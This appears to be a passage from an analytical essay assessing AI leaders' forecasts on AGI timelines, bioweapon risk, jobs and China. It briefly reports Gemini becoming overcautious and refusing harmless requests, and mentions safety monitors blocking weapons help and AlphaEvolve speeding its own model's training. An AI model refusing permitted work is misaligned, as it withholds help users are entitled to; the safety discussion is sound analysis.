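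He has largely kept to those dates. When an interviewer at Davos asked in January 2026 whether he still stood by them, he said they would not be "that far off", according to the transcript in A Letter a Day. A month later, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said progress had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two. That margin is wide for a forecast only one to two years ahead, but the dates he gave run to the end of 2027.

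### The misuse forecast and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's safety policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels. A level 2 model might describe how to make a biological weapon, but no more usefully than a search engine. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make or use such a weapon. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that shortly before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that the model might be more dangerous than they had assumed. They offered to finish the extra tests in 72 hours without sleep. He told them to take longer, and after almost a week they concluded that the model was still at level 2.

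On the show, Amodei said there was a substantial probability that a model would reach level 3 in the next three to six months. In July 2023, four days after his first appearance, he had told a Senate committee that AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks within two to three years.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, twelve weeks after the interview, with level 3 safeguards. Separate models now monitored conversations and blocked help with weapons of mass destruction, and the company tightened security to stop thieves from copying the model.

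This confirms that he was right about when Anthropic would need to act, but it is weaker evidence that the danger had arrived. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached level 3, but had not established that it had. In one of its trials, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and those using Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. But the trial was small and tested only written plans, and Anthropic both assessed the model and set the threshold. However, OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision about its ChatGPT agent that July.

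A larger experiment produced contrary evidence. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks of the kind needed to make a virus. About 5% of those with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those with only the internet, a difference small enough to be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably did not turn beginners into capable virologists, but the result provides little evidence about more advanced models or people who already have some training.

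### China and chips

The hosts also asked about the race with China. A month earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a cheap model that came close to the best American ones, and many commentators concluded that American limits on chip exports had failed. Amodei disagreed in an essay he wrote at Davos. He argued that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls every year, and that DeepSeek's costs were roughly on that trend. Companies spend the savings on better models, so the most powerful systems would continue to need more chips, perhaps millions by 2026 or 2027. Export controls could therefore still determine whether China had such systems at the same time as the United States. He feared that an authoritarian government would use them for military dominance.

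Talk of a race may give every American lab a reason to hurry. Amodei thinks a long lead allows for more caution, because a country two years ahead can use some of that time for safety, while a two-month lead is too short. This depends on the leading companies using the time that way, which the export controls don't require. American policy has since moved away from his position. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to China.

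### Entry-level jobs

In an interview with the news site Axios in May 2025, Amodei forecast the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, the prediction that Altman and Lightcap disputed on stage. He also said that unemployment could rise to between 10% and 20%.

The figure is Amodei's judgement and did not come from an economic model. He based it on how fast the models were improving and on what he saw at work. Programming made up 37% of job-related conversations with Claude in early 2025. In 79% of conversations with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, users were handing over tasks. He told his staff that Anthropic might hire more slowly because of Claude. He has also argued that AI affects a broader range of work than earlier technologies did. A displaced bookkeeper would normally look for similar office work, but AI may be learning that work at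 the same time.

So far, the evidence shows slower hiring of young people but no general collapse in employment. The Stanford payroll study found a relative decline in employment among the youngest workers. In March 2026, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. They also found that people aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations about 14% less often, though this result was barely statistically significant. Both declines fit Amodei's account of how the losses would begin, since a company that stops recruiting juniors does not have to dismiss anyone. Neither shows a loss close to half of all entry-level jobs, but his five-year window runs until 2030.

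### From building to slowing down

In his long essay of January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought the essay's remedies more interesting than its warnings. Amodei still considered it untenable to stop AI or slow it substantially, because other companies would continue if one stopped, and autocracies would continue if democracies did. He thought the pace could be moderated a little by denying China chips and using the resulting lead to build more carefully. At Davos that month, he said that without chip sales to China the race would be between him and Hassabis, and that the two of them could work something out.

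Later in the year he publicly supported slowing AI development. He asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that AI companies could discuss safety with each other. The Associated Press reported that in September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.

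This is less of a reversal than it looks, because in 2023 Amodei argued against careful people dropping out while everyone else carried on, and a slowdown covering all the leading companies avoids that problem. But he is now conceding part of Liang's point, that building more advanced models is itself a source of the danger. Such a slowdown also depends on trust between rivals, and Amodei told Bloomberg Originals that he had left OpenAI because of distrust and dishonesty. In the same interview he repeated his estimate of a 10–25% chance that civilisation collapses.

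### The charge of self-interest

Almost every step of Amodei's 2023 argument recommends something an ordinary ambitious company would want to do anyway: train the largest models, raise billions and sell the results. His warnings can also help sales by making the product sound powerful, and rules he supports could burden smaller competitors. Nvidia accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning it wanted regulation written to its own advantage. Nvidia has its own interest, because the export controls Amodei favours reduce its sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said Amodei believed that only Anthropic should build AI. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie" and replied that he wanted a race to the top (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*).

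Amodei's better reply is to point to decisions that cost Anthropic money. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he cited the delayed release of the first Claude, the work on constitutional AI and the safety policy. He has since said that safety delays have cost several hundred million dollars. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 is another example, because a general release would have brought in more revenue.

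These decisions are good evidence that Amodei means what he says, but they don't show that Anthropic will act on it when it has much more to lose, which was Roose's doubt in 2023. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central promise of its safety policy, which was not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that it made little sense to keep such a promise alone while competitors raced ahead.

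## Demis Hassabis on when AGI will come and what it needs

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, one of Anthropic's main competitors, and has been trying to build AGI for longer than either Altman or Amodei. He was a chess prodigy and a games designer before he co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought the company four years later. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

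In an interview with Big Technology, Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, and said DeepMind had always used this definition.

### February 2024: from chatbots to AGI

Hassabis first came on *Hard Fork* a few days after Google announced Gemini 1.5. The model could take in up to a million tokens (words or fragments of words) at once, enough for a whole film. Google had also just released Gemma, a family of smaller models that anyone can download and run on a laptop.

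DeepMind's 2010 business plan had allowed 20 years for AGI. Hassabis said the company was on track and that he wouldn't be surprised to see AGI within a decade, according to Shortform's summary of the episode (2024). But he thought existing techniques might stall without major innovations. In another interview that week, he said models were still poor at planning and search and lacked long-term memory of earlier conversations, according to *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, which covers both interviews. DeepMind was dividing its effort about equally between making models bigger and looking for new ideas.

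Hassabis wanted to use AI in science without waiting for AGI. AlphaFold was already helping researchers study disease, and he expected drugs designed with AI to enter clinical trials soon. He was happy to give away specialised systems like AlphaFold, but he said nobody had given him a clear answer on how to stop bad actors from misusing a frontier model once its files were public.

The hosts also asked Hassabis for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. He thought it was nonsense to give a number, since Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of the field, disagreed so completely. He would say only that the risk was not zero and that people should study it well before AGI arrived. But he could have given a wide range to reflect the experts' disagreement. Amodei's 10–25% may be wrong, but people can argue with it and see whether he changes it. Hassabis hoped to have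 a better answer in five years, by early 2029, the year he now thinks AGI could arrive.

### The suspension of Gemini's images of people

The hosts recorded that interview on 21 February. Google had recently let Gemini generate pictures of people, and users were already posting its mistakes, including images of people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms. Hassabis told the hosts that the tool should give users what they ask for. Google suspended the feature the next day, so the Times added an update to the episode notes.

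Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the cause that Friday. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people when users asked for, say, a footballer, but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as German soldiers in 1943. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Hassabis said the following Monday that he hoped to restore the feature within weeks. Google began restoring it six months later, starting with paying users.

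Testers could have caught this with a short list of historical prompts, just as they could have found Sydney in an evening. But Hassabis now believes in learning from public releases. In Hard Fork's *Google DeepMind C.E.O. Demis Hassabis on Living in an A.I. Future* (2025), he said that five or ten years earlier he might have preferred to keep such systems in a research lab. He had since concluded that 100 or even 1,000 testers could not find what tens of millions of users would. He thought it was good that the industry had been learning this while its systems were still fairly weak.

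The argument works best when mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. Google could switch off Gemini's pictures in a day, and the main harm was embarrassment. It could not have recalled Gemma, because people had their own copies. Hassabis expected things to get "very serious" in two or three years, once agents became capable. An agent can do damage before anyone switches it off.

### May 2025: what was still missing

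Hassabis gave the second interview at Google's developer conference, a day after appearing on stage with Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Brin expected AGI just before 2030 and Hassabis just after. Brin accused him of sandbagging, or giving a late date so that he could beat it.

On *Hard Fork*, Hassabis said he thought AGI would most likely come in five to ten years. The uncertainty was partly about how many more breakthroughs it would take and partly about the definition. He defined AGI as a system that can do everything the human brain can do, "even theoretically". A system that matched a typical person would be very important economically, he said, but he would not call it AGI. OpenAI's charter sets a lower bar, so OpenAI could declare AGI years before Hassabis agreed. His stricter definition also makes his forecast bolder than it sounds.

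Hassabis said AI models still fell short of AGI in invention and consistency. His standard for invention resembles Altman's test of original science. He said solving a famous mathematical conjecture would be "pretty good", but coming up with one as important as the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, would be much harder. On consistency, he said even top experts should struggle to find flaws in an AGI, whereas an average person could easily find trivial ones in the models of 2025.

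Roose mentioned a start-up where one person did what had taken 75 people at a data science company, and asked Hassabis what the other 74 should do. Hassabis suggested that they might start companies of their own, in smaller teams with better tools. He expected the next five to ten years to follow the usual pattern, in which a new technology disrupts some jobs and creates others that are often more interesting. He had not seen hard numbers on graduates losing work to AI; the Stanford payroll study of young workers came out three months later.

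Hassabis could imagine people managing a "fleet of agents" by about 2030 that built things or earned money for them. He also wanted an assistant that would protect its user's attention from social media algorithms. Roose wondered what Google's advertising team would think of that. Hassabis hoped for "radical abundance" after AGI, but said sharing it fairly would be a political question.

### AlphaEvolve

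A week before the interview, DeepMind had announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to search for better computer programs. It works in a loop:

1. A person supplies a working program and a second piece of code that scores any new version, for example by its speed.
2. The system shows a language model some of the best programs so far, with their scores, and asks for changes.
3. The scoring code runs each new version and measures the result.
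4. The system stores the promising versions and uses them in the next round of requests.

Most of the changes are useless, but the loop can run thousands of times. Roose pointed out that this makes hallucination an advantage, and Hassabis agreed that in such cases it might as well be called imagination. A strange idea does little harm when a test can reject it. Hassabis told the hosts that a small Gemini model generated the ideas and a larger one criticised them. In DeepMind's paper, however, both models propose changes and automatic tests decide between them. Using tests makes the results more trustworthy, because a plausible mistake might get past an AI critic but would usually fail a well-designed test.

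One test was multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in training a model. The method taught in schools needs 64 multiplications for two four-by-four grids, and a method from 1969 needs 49. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 and works for complex numbers.

AlphaEvolve also bears on whether AI can speed up its own development. DeepMind used it to improve some of the code that trains Gemini, the model AlphaEvolve runs on, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A better Gemini could in principle find further improvements, but even ten successive savings of that size would shorten training by less than 10%. People also still choose the problems and write the tests, and nobody can yet write a comparable test for whether a scientific question is worth asking. As Hassabis said, the method is limited to fields such as mathematics and programming, where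 a computer can check the answer.

Roose passed on a worry from someone who works on AI safety that Google might use AGI privately before announcing it, as it had done for months with AlphaEvolve. Hassabis replied that AlphaEvolve was at an early stage, posed no AGI-type risk and was separate from Gemini for now, though he did not know the details of its rollout. This answer was incomplete. According to DeepMind's announcement, Google's data centres had been running one of AlphaEvolve's improvements for over a year, and AlphaEvolve had already made the saving in Gemini's training. The gains were too small to be dangerous, but outsiders learned of them only when Google chose to disclose them.

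### November 2025 and the date for AGI

The New York Times released the third interview on 18 November 2025, the day Google launched Gemini 3. Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, joined Hassabis. Gemini 3 scored 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 21.6% for its predecessor. Hassabis said this was roughly the progress he had expected, and he kept his estimate for AGI at five to ten years, according to the summary of Hard Fork's *Google's Gemini 3 Is Here* (2025).

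He still thought AGI needed one or two more breakthroughs, possibly in world models, which learn how an environment behaves and predict what will happen next. In Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), he said he meant breakthroughs on the level of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, or the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote in his opening note to *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that Google was putting the model into its search engine on launch day, which it had never done with a new Gemini model. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, told Semafor in *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* that Google tested heavily but that nothing could replace "hundreds of millions of users". Hassabis makes the same argument for public release, applied here on a larger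 scale. A release of this size also means that a flaw the testers miss can reach far more people on the first day.

The dates Hassabis gives for AGI have changed very little. In February 2024 he said it was on schedule for 2030 and that he would not be surprised by any date up to 2034. In 2025 he gave a range of 2030 to 2035. By May 2026 he expected AGI around 2030 and considered 2029 possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). The wait he predicts has shortened mainly because time has passed, though he also stopped mentioning the later years and made his earliest date about a year sooner.

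He has been less consistent elsewhere. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes him putting AGI "probably three to five years away" immediately after saying that AI was still far from being able to invent a game like Go or the theory of relativity. The post describes these statements as hard to reconcile. They are compatible only if he expects the missing breakthroughs to come soon, and the timing of breakthroughs is hard to predict.

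Hassabis has joked that 20-year projects usually stay 20 years away, and his has not. But his predicted date has stayed the same for 16 years, so he may not be adjusting it much in response to evidence. In 2024 he said that everyone, himself included, had been surprised by how well scaling worked, which should have led him to predict an earlier date.

### Dangers and international cooperation

Hassabis worries about people misusing AI and about AI itself going wrong, and he thinks the two need different solutions. He told Axios (2025) that powerful agents were so useful that companies would build them, and that those agents would be more dangerous if bad actors used them. Later that year he named cyberattacks on energy and water systems as a possible catastrophe. In his first *Hard Fork* interview he discussed the risk that AI would concentrate wealth and power.

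On DeepMind's own podcast, Hassabis favoured a "CERN for AI" for the last few years before AGI (*Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*). CERN is the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. On *Hard Fork* in May 2025, he asked for something more modest: international norms for using AI, and agreed tests of safety and reliability, which he said did not yet exist. He saw both sides of the argument over export controls, which Amodei firmly supports. He hoped AGI would arrive towards the later end of his range so that countries had time to cooperate.

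By June 2026 Hassabis was worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs and wanted regulation quick enough to keep up, he said in a talk at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). By his own forecast for AGI, three or four years remained to arrange all this. A joint laboratory would also require Google and its rivals to share their most valuable research, and none of them has a commercial reason to do so.

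### Sundar Pichai in May 2026

Hassabis's boss, Sundar Pichai, returned to *Hard Fork* after Google's 2026 developer conference, where Hassabis had said that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". Pichai explained that Hassabis was using "singularity" to mean the arrival of AGI, by 2030 or so. In Hard Fork's *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (2026), Pichai said he could not tell whether AGI was three to five or five to ten years away, but that recent progress made him lean towards the shorter range.

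Hassabis and Pichai differ more in how much AGI matters to their plans. AGI is Hassabis's goal, and he has a strict test for it. Pichai said that even if AGI took ten years, the technology would be so powerful in three that people should prepare now. His approach avoids arguments about definitions, but it doesn't indicate when extra precautions should begin.

The hosts asked what Google would do if it reached recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems rapidly make better versions of themselves. Pichai said no one had reached that point yet, and that a responsible lab approaching it would consult widely outside the company. He added that "we all have to avoid race conditions" at that stage. He did not say whom Google would consult or what would make it stop. On regulation, he talked mostly about the US government, while Hassabis puts more weight on international agreement. Pichai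 called a planned White House order on AI "prudent" and wanted companies and agencies to coordinate on cybersecurity without slowing things down too much.

### Progress on the missing abilities

Long tasks are no longer an obvious weakness of AI. In May 2025 Hassabis said coding agents could not do things on their own. A year later Pichai said Google's agents could build a simple operating system in 12 hours, work that would take a person thousands of hours.

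AI has also made progress on invention. AlphaEvolve found a new way to multiply matrices, and models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. But people had posed those problems, and Hassabis's harder test was for AI to come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis.

In StationLM's *How to Build the Future*, Hassabis makes the same distinction between solving a hypothesis and coming up with an interesting one. He also expects AGI to need continual learning (learning from new experience after training ends), long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory, all of which he lists as unsolved.

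Consistency matters more when agents work alone for hours, and Pichai's remarks suggest that this gap remained in May 2026. He told Hard Fork that people would back off if an agent did something unexpected, and that attackers could hack such systems. He wanted to win users' trust gradually, as Google had done with self-driving cars. He also admitted that Google's models were a bit behind the best at following instructions and long programming tasks.
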